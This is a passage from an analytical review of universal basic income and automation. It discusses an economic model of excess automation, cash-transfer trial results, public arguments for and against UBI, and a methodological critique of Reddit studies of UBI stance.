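2. The displaced worker recovers 30% of her lost wages through a new job or benefits. She would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales.
3. Seven identical firms share the industry's sales equally. The firm that automates the task loses only $5 in sales, and its six competitors lose $30.
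4. Tasks become harder to automate as a firm goes on. The cost of integrating AI into the next task rises by $1 for every percentage point of tasks that the firm has already automated.

Each firm keeps automating until the integration cost reaches $65, which is the $70 saving minus its own $5 loss in sales, so it automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms could make a binding agreement to maximise their combined profits, they would count the full $35 loss and automate only 35%. In general, a firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the industry's lost sales per task, *N* the number of firms and *k* the rate at which integration costs rise. The share that maximises the firms' combined profits is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

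In this model, UBI raises everyone's income and therefore total spending. But people receive it whether or not they have a job, so it does not change how much a firm saves or loses by automating one more task, and firms still automate 65% of their tasks. UBI may increase automation if higher profits attract new firms, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

A tax of $30 on each automated task would make firms account for the losses they cause their competitors, and they would stop automating at 35%. A tax on profits would not have this effect, because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. Polls about taxing AI companies to pay for UBI usually don't specify the kind of tax, although in this model only a tax on automation itself would slow job losses.

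A payment only to displaced workers works differently. If it raised the share of lost wages they recover from 30% to 60%, the industry would lose $20 per task instead of $35. Firms would then automate about 67% of their tasks, slightly more than before, but the level that is best for all firms together would rise to 50%. The gap between the two levels would shrink because each layoff would do less damage, even though the number of layoffs would not fall.

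These results depend on strong assumptions. In the basic version of the model, all firms are identical, wages are fixed and the owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and still find that firms automate too much. The result for UBI follows almost directly from treating UBI as a fixed addition to spending, and they caution against applying the result to all UBI designs. If UBI allowed workers to hold out for higher pay, for example, automating their jobs would save firms more. The model has not been tested against data on how firms behave when their customers receive a basic income.

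The model is a good argument against relying on UBI to save jobs, but a weak one against using UBI to support people who have lost their jobs.

### Freedom, bargaining power and intrusive benefits

The argument that UBI would make workers freer is much older than worries about AI. A worker with an independent income can refuse a bad job or leave an abusive employer, and the threat to leave may bring better pay. Dutch proponents described UBI as liberating and as the end of "wage slavery". Some Hungarian students instead associated UBI with their country's socialist past and with dictatorship.

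The evidence on bargaining power is mixed. In a German trial, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years from 2021 (DIW Berlin, *Basic Income Pilot Project*). Many recipients reported that the safety net had improved their bargaining position at work and reduced stress, according to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026). But *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on how often people in the trial changed jobs. An American trial, described below, found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs. Recipients may feel more secure without getting better terms from their employers.

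Trials may underestimate this effect, because an employer can easily replace a worker who has a basic income with someone who doesn't. If everyone had one, employers might have to improve their offers. But automation weakens the argument, because workers gain little by threatening to resign when a machine can do their job.

Another old argument is that existing benefits are intrusive and punish people for working. Dutch users complained about humiliating courses that prepared people for jobs that did not exist, and about losing benefits as soon as they earned something. Supporters of UBI disagreed about why it would get more people into work. Some thought people would look for jobs more willingly if the state trusted them. Others wanted a payment too small to live on, so that recipients would have to earn the rest.

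A government can make benefits less intrusive without paying everybody. About a dozen Dutch municipalities began experiments in which people on social assistance faced fewer conditions. The organisers called them "trust experiments", partly to avoid the controversy over UBI. UBI supporters can answer that officials must still check people's incomes as long as a benefit is only for the poor.

### Whether people would stop working

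The fear that UBI would make people idle came up in the Hungarian interviews and was among the most common arguments in the Dutch tweets. Randomised trials of regular cash payments provide better evidence on this argument than on most of the others.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025) analyses the best American evidence, a trial by the research organisation OpenResearch. Two non-profits paid 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, which the larger payment raised by about 40%.

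| Outcome | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|
| Share of recipients in the labour market | 3.9 percentage points lower |
| Recipients' working hours | 1 to 2 hours a week fewer |
| Partners' working hours | A similar reduction |
| Recipients' yearly income, not counting the payments | About $1,800 lower |
| Quality of jobs | No improvement |
| Well-being | Higher in the first year, then back to the level of the control group |

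The payment therefore caused roughly one recipient in 26 to leave the labour market or stay out of it. This contradicts the claim that cash has no effect on work, though it is far from a mass withdrawal. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare or looking for work, and they ruled out wage gains of more than 60 cents an hour. The results give little support to the hope that people would use the money to find better jobs or care for relatives.

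The German trial found no effect on whether people had a job, and a small shift toward part-time work was not statistically significant. The results make a large effect unlikely, but a trial with only 122 recipients could easily miss an effect as small as the American one. WU Vienna nonetheless presents the results as disproving the belief that UBI makes people stop working. The gains in well-being lasted longer than in the United States, and about 80% of them were still detectable more than a year after the payments ended.

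Reviews of American pilots have reached different conclusions about the effect on work. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, found that the pilots' average results were consistent with no appreciable disincentive to work. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 30 randomised pilots with published results on employment. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points across all 30, but fell by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients.

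The larger pilots deserve more weight. Across the 30 pilots, the median number of recipients was 151 and the median control group had 175 people. With those numbers, the margin of error for the difference in employment would be about 11 percentage points, too wide to reliably distinguish a three-point fall from no change. Among pilots with known dropout rates, an average of 37% of participants were missing from the final results. But size does not guarantee quality, since the largest pilot, in Los Angeles, lost 55% of its sample. In the OpenResearch trial, by contrast, 96% of participants answered the final survey.

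Even a perfect trial could not show what a permanent UBI would do, because recipients who know that the money will stop after three years have a reason to keep their jobs. They also don't pay the higher taxes that would fund a national scheme and could further discourage work. The argument that a UBI would make people idle is much weaker if automation removes most jobs. Herke and Vicsek note that some people's willingness to live without work could then reduce social tension. But during a gradual transition, hospitals and builders would still need staff, so a fall in the number of people willing to work would still be a problem.

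### Work as a source of meaning

Many of the Hungarian students would have objected to UBI even if it did not make anyone lazy. They said work gives people dignity and a daily routine, and that life without it would be meaningless. They almost always meant paid work. Advocates of UBI often reply that caring for relatives, volunteering and studying are valuable too, but the students did not mention this argument.

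UBI doesn't stop anybody from having a job, so today people who find meaning in work could continue, and those who find it elsewhere would have more freedom to do so. This is a weaker answer to the argument about meaning in a future without enough jobs, because UBI could pay a former accountant's rent but could not give her back her profession. The argument may therefore explain part of the preference for jobs over income in the polls.

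But a job guarantee might not solve the problem, because people might find it humiliating to be paid for work a machine could do better. Several American voters looked for purpose in work they thought machines could never do well, such as therapy and skilled trades. One Republican woman doubted that such work could employ everybody and asked whether they were all supposed to be landscapers.

Neither the German nor the American cash trial shows how people feel after years without a job in a society where work is scarce. The payments did not make recipients unhappy in either trial, but most people in the German one kept working, and few in the American one stopped because of the money.

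### Who deserves the money

Rossetti and colleagues found that people in Tilburg often judged UBI by whether recipients deserved support, for example because they were in need. According to Herke and Vicsek's summary of the interviews, people objected to paying the rich, who do not need the money, and thought that recipients should do something in return. Some of the Hungarian students likewise considered it unfair to pay the rich, while others considered it unfair to pay people who don't work.

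Some objections were about particular groups. Dutch opponents wrote that UBI would attract immigrants. A few Hungarian students said it might work in Germany or Japan but Hungarians would exploit it, and some of them mentioned the Roma minority. Automation would do little to change such views, because they concern who belongs to the community rather than why people are out of work.

Advocates have a good answer to the objection that a basic income would go to the rich, since taxes can take back more than the payment gives them. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs and the political scientist Yannick Vanderborght answer the objection about paying people who choose not to work by arguing that the present system is already unfair. Rich people can live without working while poor people cannot, and much of the work that women do at home is unpaid. Advocates can also point to automation, since it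 makes little sense to blame people for not taking jobs that no longer exist.

Many supporters would rather add a condition. *Broad support for generous but conditional basic income among Dutch voters* (2023), a report on research by Tilburg University sociologists, found that most Dutch proponents favoured a "participation income", which everyone could receive in return for a socially useful task such as volunteering, informal care or education. They also wanted it to be higher than the current subsistence minimum. The condition would answer the objection that people get something for nothing, but officials would have to check that recipients had done their tasks, which would bring back some of the supervision that other supporters hope to abolish.

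### What it would cost

Who would pay for UBI was the most central argument in the Dutch network, meaning that it came up alongside a wide range of other arguments. Opponents called UBI unaffordable and utopian, and proponents usually replied that it would save money on bureaucracy. Neither side dominated the discussion, perhaps partly because people can mean two different things by cost.

Gross cost is the total the government pays out. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, would cost about $3.24 trillion a year. Net cost is what remains after subtracting the money people pay back through the taxes that fund the payments. The following example uses invented tax amounts and divides the adults into three groups of 90 million.

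| Group | Payment per person | Extra tax per person | Gain or loss per person | Gain or loss for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower incomes | $12,000 | $2,000 | +$10,000 | +$900 billion |
| Middle incomes | $12,000 | $10,000 | +$2,000 | +$180 billion |
| Higher incomes | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 | −$1,080 billion |

The extra taxes cover the whole $3.24 trillion, but only $1.08 trillion moves from one group to another. The rest returns to the people who paid it. So the net cost in this example is a third of the gross cost, though a different tax system would change it.

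Opponents exaggerate how much taxpayers would lose when they quote only the gross cost. Supporters who quote only the net cost leave out that the government must still collect an extra $3.24 trillion, and that the higher tax rates may discourage people from working. Abolishing other benefits could free up some of the money, but the people who now receive them would gain less from a basic income. Savings on administration could not cover much of the bill, because most welfare spending goes to recipients.

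People who work less also pay less tax. In the German trial, Bernhard and colleagues estimated that the shift to part-time work would cost the government tax revenue equal to about 7.5% of the payments. The same proportion of the American example would be about $240 billion a year. This figure is rough because the German estimate is uncertain and the two countries have different taxes.

Automation could make UBI easier to afford if it greatly increased production and the government managed to tax the gains. Herke and Vicsek found that students who questioned whether workers could sustain the system did not mention robot taxes. They mostly pictured a shrinking number of workers supporting everyone else. That worry is reasonable if taxes continue to fall mainly on wages.

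A related fear is that prices or rents would rise and cancel out the payment. Dutch labour parties and unions worried that earlier proposals would set off a wage-price spiral. The usual reply is that a tax-funded UBI moves spending power from some people to others without creating much more of it. This is a good answer for the overall price level but a weaker one for rents, because tenants on low incomes would have more to spend and landlords could charge more where builders cannot add homes quickly.

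Trials cannot show whether a basic income would raise prices, because a thousand recipients are too few to affect rents in a large city. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model cannot test this either, because the amount of goods is fixed in its basic version, so any extra spending must raise prices.

### What it would replace

Some opponents worry that UBI would be too small. Dutch users on the left feared that it would demolish social security and leave people who cannot work in poverty. Herke and Vicsek cite some evidence for this from 2017 OECD calculations, which found that in some countries a UBI funded only from the existing benefits budget would target the poor less effectively than current benefits do. Spreading the same money over everyone leaves less for people who now receive the most.

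Supporters can avoid this by keeping disability and housing benefits alongside UBI, but the scheme then costs more and simplifies the welfare system less. Doubling the payment in the American example to $2,000 a month would raise its gross cost to about $6.5 trillion. One Dutch user summed up the dilemma by calling UBI "anti-social or unaffordable". Automation could make the choice less painful by increasing wealth, but the argument would arise even without automation.

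The objections from left and right concern different versions of the policy. Dutch socialists who opposed UBI expected it to cut welfare, while opponents on the right expected higher taxes and more redistribution. Proponents also disagreed about whether it would expand or shrink the welfare state. They combined left-wing and free-market arguments, but this did not attract politicians from across the spectrum. Among the politicians who supported UBI, 47% belonged to the Green Left party and 27% to the Socialist Party. Among those who opposed it, 36% were Liberals and 29% were Socialists. Only 49 politicians took part in the whole debate, so these percentages describe few people. Still, they show why labelling comments simply as for or against UBI groups people who want a more generous welfare state with people who want a smaller one.

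## Reddit comments: what 1.2 million of them showed

Sorting comments into those for and against UBI doesn't show what kind of UBI commenters want, but it lets researchers track the balance of opinion across far more comments than anyone could read. Kim, Veselovsky and Anderson (2025) did this for Reddit in *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse*. Reddit is divided into topic communities called subreddits, whose names begin with r/, where users post links or short texts and others comment on them. The study collected 1.22 million comments posted between January 2014 and June 2022 that mentioned basic income by name, written by about 340,000 users in 9,827 subreddits.

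The researchers had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, label 10,000 of the comments as supportive of UBI, neutral or against it. They used these labels to train a smaller model, a classifier, which then labelled the whole collection. The classifier agreed with a human reader on only 61% of a small test sample, so its labels are more useful for large groups of comments than for any single one.

The researchers scored each supportive comment +1, each neutral one 0 and each opposed one −1, then averaged the scores for each quarter. The average is therefore the share of comments that were supportive minus the share that were opposed. A score of 0.35 could mean that 50% of comments were supportive and 15% opposed, or that 35% were supportive and none opposed. Some pollsters report net support in the same way, but they count people rather than comments.

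### A decline from 2016 and a recovery from 2019

Supportive comments outnumbered opposed ones by a wide margin in every quarter, and the average stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. The average fell from June 2016 to March 2019, then rose until the data end in June 2022.

Kim and colleagues note that this pattern seems to fit the 2016 US presidential election and Andrew Yang's campaign. The timing is weak evidence of a cause, because one fall and one rise will coincide with many events. Yang was already campaigning when the recovery began, but he dropped out in February 2020 and the recovery continued for more than two years. During that time, the pandemic led governments to send money to households, which may have made regular cash payments seem more normal. The quarterly averages cannot separate these explanations.

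### Separating who comments from what they write

The average can fall for two quite different reasons. People who dislike UBI may start to write a larger share of the comments, or the usual commenters may become less favourable. To tell these apart, Kim and colleagues divided the comments into groups and used the fact that the overall stance is a weighted average:

*L*(*t*) = sum over all groups *g* of *P*ₜ(*g*) × *L*ₜ(*g*)

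Here *L*(*t*) is the overall stance in quarter *t*, *P*ₜ(*g*) is the share of comments from group *g*, and *L*ₜ(*g*) is that group's average stance. The following example uses invented numbers for two groups.

| Situation | Share of group A | Share of group B | Stance of A | Stance of B | Overall stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 40% | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.20 |
| The shares swap | 40% | 60% | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
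| Both stances fall by 0.1 | 60% | 40% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| Both changes happen | 40% | 60% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.00 |

The overall figure falls from 0.20 to 0.10 whether the two groups swap shares or both stances fall, so that figure alone cannot show which happened. If the shares swapped, neither group has changed its view of UBI.

Kim and colleagues therefore calculated two hypothetical trends for each way of grouping the comments. The first fixed each group's stance at its average for the whole period and let only the shares vary, while the second fixed the shares at their averages and let only the stances vary. In the example where both changes happen, the average stance is 0.35 for group A and −0.15 for group B. With these stances fixed, the swap in shares lowers the overall figure from 0.15 to 0.05. The fall in stances lowers it by the same amount when each group's share is fixed at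 its average of 50%. Each change thus accounts for half of the total fall of 0.20.

The researchers then compared each imaginary history with the real one. They calculated the correlation between the two, which is 1 if they always move together, and added up the gaps between them over the 34 quarters. Dividing these totals by 34 gives the average errors below.

| How the comments were grouped | Only shares vary: correlation | Only shares vary: average error | Only stances vary: correlation | Only stances vary: average error |
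|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the comment | 0.126 | 0.039 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| Year the author joined the discussion on Reddit | 0.791 | 0.048 | 0.994 | 0.005 |
| Partisan leaning of the subreddit | 0.462 | 0.036 | 0.971 | 0.009 |
| Affluence of the subreddit | 0.320 | 0.038 | 0.984 | 0.007 |
| Age leaning of the subreddit | −0.111 | 0.040 | 0.981 | 0.008 |
| Gender leaning of the subreddit | 0.312 | 0.038 | 0.988 | 0.006 |

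Kim and colleagues mix up the names of the two scenarios in parts of their text, but their tables label them clearly. For all six groupings, the scenario in which only stances varied was very close to the real history. Two other measures of distance between the lines gave the same result.

The errors also indicate that the swings were modest. The history in which only the shares of topics varied was almost unrelated to the real one, yet its average differed from the real average by only 0.039 in a typical quarter. The average would change by about that much if two in every hundred comments switched from support to opposition.

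### Topics and generations of users

The researchers sorted the comments into 15 topics, such as taxes, living costs and economic systems. The correlation of 0.126 is strong evidence against the idea that support fell because people began to talk more about the aspects of UBI they liked least. Comments on most topics became less favourable and then more favourable at about the same time. Kim and colleagues give wages and working conditions as an example of a subject that can make UBI look good one year and worse later.

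The researchers also grouped commenters into cohorts by the year of their first Reddit comment, whether or not it was about UBI. Newer cohorts were less favourable to UBI than older ones. The gap was over 0.13 points before 2019 and under 0.10 after 2020. Within each cohort, the average also fell between 2016 and 2019.

Since new users were less favourable, their arrival should have lowered the overall average. The history in which only the cohorts' shares varied rose and fell at similar times to the real one, with a correlation of 0.791, but it had the largest average error, 0.048. A correlation doesn't depend on the level of a line or the size of its swings, so a line that was always 0.05 too low, or that moved half as much as the real average, could still correlate perfectly with it.

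Kim and colleagues conclude that changes of stance within cohorts best explain the overall trend. The correlation of 0.994 supports this, but the calculation behind it did not hold the mix of users completely constant. People who joined Reddit in 2018 could not have commented in 2014, so the researchers rescaled the shares in each quarter to add up to 100% for the cohorts that existed by then, which meant the mix still changed as new cohorts joined.

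Suppose an old cohort has a fixed weight of 60% and a constant stance of 0.4, and a new one has a fixed weight of 40% and a constant stance of 0.3. Before the new users arrive, the average includes only the old cohort, so it is 0.40. Afterwards it is 0.36. The scenario is meant to show only changes of stance, but the average falls even though neither cohort changed its stance. In the actual data this effect may be small, since the cohorts did become less favourable individually. Still, some of the good fit attributed to change within cohorts is due to new arrivals.

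Kim and colleagues also describe the shares of cohorts and partisan groups as statistically significant influences. Their p-values match those from a standard test that treats the 34 quarters as independent. Neighbouring quarters resemble each other, so they provide less information than 34 independent quarters would, and the evidence for these influences is weaker than the p-values imply.

### How a subreddit gets a political leaning

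Reddit does not ask its users how they vote or what they earn. Kim and colleagues estimated the leanings of subreddits with a method from Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*. It uses only the record of who comments where and ignores what people write. For partisan leaning, it works in five steps:

1. A computer program represents each subreddit as a list of 150 numbers, called an embedding. Subreddits with similar commenters get similar numbers.
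2. The researchers choose two subreddits that differ mainly in politics, r/democrats and r/Conservative, and subtract the numbers of one from those of the other. The result is a direction that runs from left to right.
3. The program finds nine more pairs that differ in nearly the same way, such as the question-and-answer forums for supporters of Hillary Clinton and of Donald Trump. It averages the ten directions to make the result less dependent on any one pair.
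4. Every other subreddit gets a score for how similar its commenters are to those on the right-hand side of the pairs, minus how similar they are to those on the left-hand side.
5. Kim and colleagues rank the subreddits by score and divide them into five groups of equal size, from left-wing to right-wing.

The same procedure produces scores for age, starting from r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups, and for gender, starting from r/AskMen and r/AskWomen. The starting pair for affluence is r/vagabond and r/backpacking, which both attract people who travel with few possessions, but for different reasons.

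A subreddit can have a partisan score without being about politics. For example, r/LesbianGamers scores well to the left because its members also comment in left-leaning communities. Members of a subreddit scored as left-wing may therefore mostly discuss video games and mention UBI only occasionally.

Waller and Anderson tested the partisan scores on subreddits whose descriptions state a political side, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the score and that side. In a harder test, they compared the scores of city subreddits with the Republican margin in those cities in the 2016 election. The correlation was only 0.39, so the scores accounted for about 15% of the variation in the vote. This may be because people who comment in a city's subreddit differ from its voters.

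The gender scores did better. Across subreddits for particular occupations, they correlated at 0.89 with the proportions of men and women in those jobs. Kim and colleagues report no similar check for the affluence scores.

Waller and Anderson stress that the scores describe communities, not the people in them. A socialist who argues with conservatives in a right-wing subreddit counts toward that subreddit's average. The method also gives each subreddit one score for the whole period, so it misses changes in a community's membership. Unlike among American voters, communities with older users leaned left and those with younger users leaned right.

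The embeddings cover only the largest subreddits, which contain 1.12 million (about 91%) of the UBI comments. Most of the comments come from communities that lean older and male, so the averages for young and female communities are based on few comments and fluctuate from quarter to quarter.

### Rich and poor communities after 2019

As support recovered, it rose much more in the least affluent communities than elsewhere and hardly changed in the most affluent ones, so the gap between them widened. Kim and colleagues found no such widening between left-wing and right-wing communities.

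This agrees with the OECD survey, in which people with higher incomes were less supportive of UBI. A plausible reason is that the pandemic hit people with little money hardest, just when relief payments showed that governments could send cash quickly. The evidence for this is thin, because a low affluence score means only that a community's commenters resemble those of forums like r/vagabond, and many of the community's commenters could have had good incomes.

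More surprisingly, the partisan gap did not grow, even though Yang was running as a Democrat. But the average for right-wing communities also includes comments by left-wing visitors, which may have been more favourable.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

Kim and colleagues argue that their imaginary histories come closer than ordinary regression to explaining what drove the change in stance. But the calculation only divides the change between the shares and the stances of whatever groups the researchers choose, and it attributes to stance everything those groups fail to capture.

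The high correlations for all six groupings could mean that opinion changed broadly across Reddit, or that none of the groupings captured the difference that mattered. Suppose the researchers had instead grouped authors by whether their usernames began with a letter from the first or second half of the alphabet. Both groups would have had almost the same average stance in every quarter, so letting only the stances vary would have reproduced the real history almost perfectly, whatever had caused it.

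The calculation may not account for differences between individual subreddits. The ten with the most UBI comments include r/YangForPresidentHQ, a forum for supporters of Yang's campaign. As it filled with enthusiastic comments, it would have raised the average of whichever partisan group it belonged to. The calculation would count this as a change of stance within the group, although it came from a change in where people were commenting. Treating each large subreddit as its own group would show how much this mattered.

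A cohort's average stance can also change because different members comment, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, the cohort that joined Reddit in 2012 might have 50 members who support UBI and 50 who oppose it, with support scored as 1 and opposition as −1. If 40 supporters and 10 opponents write one comment each in 2015, the average stance is 0.6. If 30 supporters and 20 opponents do so in 2018, it falls to 0.2.

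Something like this may well have happened. When few people had heard of UBI, most of those who brought it up were probably enthusiasts. As the idea became better known, sceptics had more reason to respond, and Yang's campaign later gave supporters a reason to speak up again. This would lower and then raise the average in every cohort and on nearly every topic at once, which is the pattern Kim and colleagues found.

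The obvious test of persuasion is to follow the same commenters over time. This would be possible only for a minority, since the average commenter wrote 3.6 comments about UBI in eight and a half years. People who keep returning to the subject may also have unusually firm views. Even so, comparing what the same people wrote in 2016 and 2019 would give much better evidence than comparing cohort averages.

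Waller and Anderson did follow individuals in their own study, which measured how far Reddit's political discussion was from the political centre. The distance rose sharply in 2016. Users who had just begun to comment on politics wrote 38% of that year's political comments but accounted for more than half of the rise. Among existing users, the share who moved substantially toward either extreme within twelve months was between 1.9% and 3.3% before 2016 and peaked at 11.3% in November 2016.

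Most of Reddit's political polarisation did not come from individuals becoming more extreme, even though every active cohort became more polarised during 2016. This finding was one reason Kim and colleagues looked at cohorts, and it is also a good reason to be cautious about their result. But where people comment is different from what they think of a policy, so more of the UBI trend could have come from people changing their minds.

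### Automation in the UBI comments

One of the 15 topics, automation and jobs, covers comments about job losses and whether UBI would be a remedy. Its most typical words include *robot*, *machine*, *replace* and *future*. In a supportive comment from r/technology that Kim and colleagues quote, a user argues for UBI as a remedy for job losses, predicting that today's kinds of jobs will be gone in 30 years.

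The study contains almost no results on automation. Its figures show only the five largest topics, which were welfare programmes, wages and working conditions, economic systems, taxes and political affiliations. About 67% of the comments dealt with at least one of these. Automation was a smaller topic than any of the five, but the researchers do not give its share. They also do not say whether comments about automation were more favourable to UBI than others, so this question, the most direct one about UBI and automation, remains unanswered for Reddit.

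Automation's modest rank is consistent with the Dutch tweets, but it may understate how often automation prompted the discussion. The researchers' list of subreddits with the most UBI comments starts with r/Futurology, a forum about future technology. If someone replies to an article about self-driving lorries by asking who would pay for UBI, the comment is about taxes even though automation prompted it.

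The researchers also discarded a broad topic that mixed discussions of automation with welfare and human nature. A second model then reassigned topics to the comments, so it is unclear how many of these discussions ended up under the automation topic. An easy and more direct way to check the argument would be to compare the stance of comments that contain words such as *robot* or *automation* with that of the rest.

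### How people on Reddit talked about robots and automation

Reddit comments about automation were more often positive than those about AI or robots. Savela, Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Emotional talk about robotic technologies on Reddit*, collected comments from 2006 to 2018 that contained one of six terms for robotic technologies, and used software to score the emotional tone of the words in each comment. The software rated 63% of the comments about automation as positive, compared with 57% of those about AI and 51% of those about robots.

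This does not mean that most users welcomed the loss of jobs to machines, because people also use "automation" for software that saves them effort and lights that turn themselves on. Words about the home went with a more positive tone in comments about automation, but a less positive one in comments about robots and AI. The software that rated tone also agreed only loosely with human raters.

Comments about robots and AI were more likely to be positive when they contained more words about the future, but comments about automation were less likely to be. Savela and colleagues' estimate implies that a comment about automation with a ten-percentage-point higher share of future-related words was 6.5 points less likely to be positive. A difference that large would be unusual, since such words made up under 2% of the typical comment. An ordinary difference lowered the chance by about 1.4 points.

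The result fits the idea that people associate the future of automation with losing jobs, but the effect is tiny and the researchers did not test this explanation. Words about work were hardly related to tone in comments about automation, but in comments about AI they went with a clearly more positive tone. Before 2019, many Reddit users apparently saw AI at work more as an opportunity than a threat.

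### After ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues' data end five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the comments come from a time when people who worried about automation were thinking of factory robots, self-checkout tills and self-driving lorries. No published study appears to have applied their measure of stance toward UBI to later comments, so more recent research on Reddit offers only indirect evidence of attitudes since then.

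*In GPT we trust* (Fodor and Boncz, 2026) comes closest, covering more than ten years of discussion about AI and work. It used software to sort about 100,000 comments from 37 forums into 23 topics, one of which was UBI. A longer account in Boncz's doctoral thesis lists UBI third, and the software normally numbers topics from the largest down, so it was probably one of the most common. People who talk about AI taking jobs evidently bring up UBI often, even though automation was not among the main subjects in discussions of UBI.

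These two findings are compatible. People discussing job losses naturally turn to what should be done about them, while a discussion of UBI can start from poverty, taxes or an election. But UBI may also rank high because about 80% of the comments came from r/Futurology, where it has long been a favourite subject.

Fodor and Boncz measured the emotions expressed in the comments, not the positions commenters took. The thesis describes the overall attitude to AI and the future of work as mostly negative, while the published abstract calls it mixed, but neither describes opinions of UBI.

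The researchers also found that comments about AI in general dealt with mass unemployment and its effects on society, while those about ChatGPT mostly dealt with which tasks it could take over. Fodor and Boncz suggest that this is because earlier machines threatened drivers and cashiers, while ChatGPT could do part of the work of Reddit's mostly young and educated users. On this explanation, users no longer had to guess about its effects. If this is right, they may have come to see AI as a more personal issue without seeing UBI as more relevant, since people who expect their jobs to change need a replacement income less than people who expect to lose them.

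The abstract also reports a more positive outlook after the release of ChatGPT. r/ChatGPT supplied nearly 11,000 of the comments, and their most common emotion was surprise, which the researchers count as positive. In r/Futurology it was anger. Adding a new forum of people curious about the technology would make the average more positive even if nobody in r/Futurology had become more positive. Fodor and Boncz do not separate this effect from changes in outlook within each forum, although their data would allow them to.

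*AI as a threat?* (2025), a preprint by Ton of Central European University, analyses what people said about AI in their own work on 72 forums for particular occupations, from actuary to firefighter, between 2009 and 2024. Many users worried about losing their jobs, but they also increasingly used AI and thought it made them more productive. People in jobs that rely on mathematics and problem-solving were less worried about being replaced, while those in teaching and sales talked more about how to use AI.

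Ton's analysis also suggests that the release of ChatGPT affected these attitudes. It uses the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining data from groups that the event did not affect. Such groups are hard to find here, because people in nearly every occupation had probably heard of ChatGPT by 2023.

*ECHO*, a Princeton University project, drew on a larger collection of 6.5 million posts and 56 million comments from 20 subreddits for creative workers, professionals and educators. It found that AI's effects on work went beyond job loss, as some people adapted by using AI tools and others moved into new roles. These accounts do not show how common each outcome is.

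How common fear of job loss appears depends heavily on which discussions researchers collect. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), job displacement was the largest theme in Reddit comments about AI and work, at 34.9%, and UBI came up as a response to it. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of education forums, only 0.9% of posts were about AI replacing jobs.

The second figure leaves out posts about users' own careers and finances, which that study counted separately. The posts it includes were mostly general speculation about whole professions. Even with the personal worries added, the figure would not measure how common job fears are, because teachers and students had many other reasons to discuss AI, such as cheating and homework. Neither percentage estimates how many Reddit users fear for their jobs.

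None of these studies tested whether the users who worry about AI are also the ones who support UBI. Reddit is well suited to such a test because a researcher can read what the same account wrote in different forums over several years. For example, a researcher could find people who reported in an occupational forum that they had lost work to AI, and compare what they wrote about UBI before and after the loss. The number of suitable accounts might be small, though, because each user would need to have mentioned UBI at both times.

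## Who comments, and which comments are counted

An opinion about UBI gets into a collection of Reddit comments only if someone who holds it uses Reddit, cares enough to write about the policy and includes words that the researchers search for, and if moderators leave the comment up. If supporters meet any of these conditions more often than opponents, the collection will tend to overstate support.

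Suppose that 450 of 1,000 people favour UBI and 550 oppose it. If 6% of supporters and 2% of opponents comment on it, there are 27 supporters and 11 opponents commenting, so 71% of commenters are supporters. If the supporters write five comments each and the opponents write three, 80% of the comments are supportive. Moderators then remove 5% of the supportive comments and 15% of the opposing ones. The search terms catch 80% of the remaining supportive comments but only half of the remaining opposing ones.

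| Step | Supportive | Opposed | Share supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the population | 450 | 550 | 45% |
| People who comment | 27 | 11 | 71% |
| Comments they write | 135 | 33 | 80% |
| Comments left after moderation | 128 | 28 | 82% |
| Comments the search terms catch | 103 | 14 | 88% |

These rates are invented, and at some steps the real ones could favour opponents. But the arithmetic is general. Each step multiplies the odds, meaning the number of supporters divided by the number of opponents, by the ratio of the two sides' rates:

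odds in the collection = odds in the population × ratio of commenting rates × ratio of comments per person × ratio of survival rates × ratio of catch rates

In the example, the odds start at 0.82, and the four ratios (3, 1.67, 1.12 and 1.6) raise them to about 7.3. A researcher sees only the final odds, which would mean that 88% of the population supports UBI if the four ratios multiplied to 1, but only 27% if they multiplied to 20.

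Yang's campaign may have prompted existing supporters to comment, which can raise the supportive share of comments more than winning new supporters does. If support in the population rose from 45% to 50%, the supportive share of comments would rise from 80% to 83%. If support stayed at 45% but 8% of supporters commented instead of 6%, the share would rise to 85%.

### Who uses Reddit

In the first half of 2026, 25% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they ever used Reddit. The share varied widely between groups.

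| Characteristic | Share who use Reddit |
|---|---|
| Age | 18–29: 40%; 30–49: 35%; 50–64: 18%; 65 and over: 6% |
| Sex | Men: 27%; women: 23% |
| Education | High school or less: 12%; some college: 27%; college graduates: 36% |
| Household income | Under $30,000: 16%; $30,000–69,999: 20%; $70,000–99,999: 27%; $100,000 or more: 36% |
| Party, including people who lean toward it | Republicans: 20%; Democrats: 32% |

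These differences may have only a small effect on measured support for UBI. Suppose that the two parties are equally large and that 60% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans favour UBI, whether or not they use Reddit. Overall support would be 42.5%. Among Reddit users in the two parties, 62% would be Democrats and support would be 46.5%. This difference of four points is small compared with the 26 points that unequal commenting rates added in the first example. Reddit users also tend to have higher incomes, and people with higher incomes were less supportive of UBI in the OECD survey, so the income bias partly offsets the party bias.

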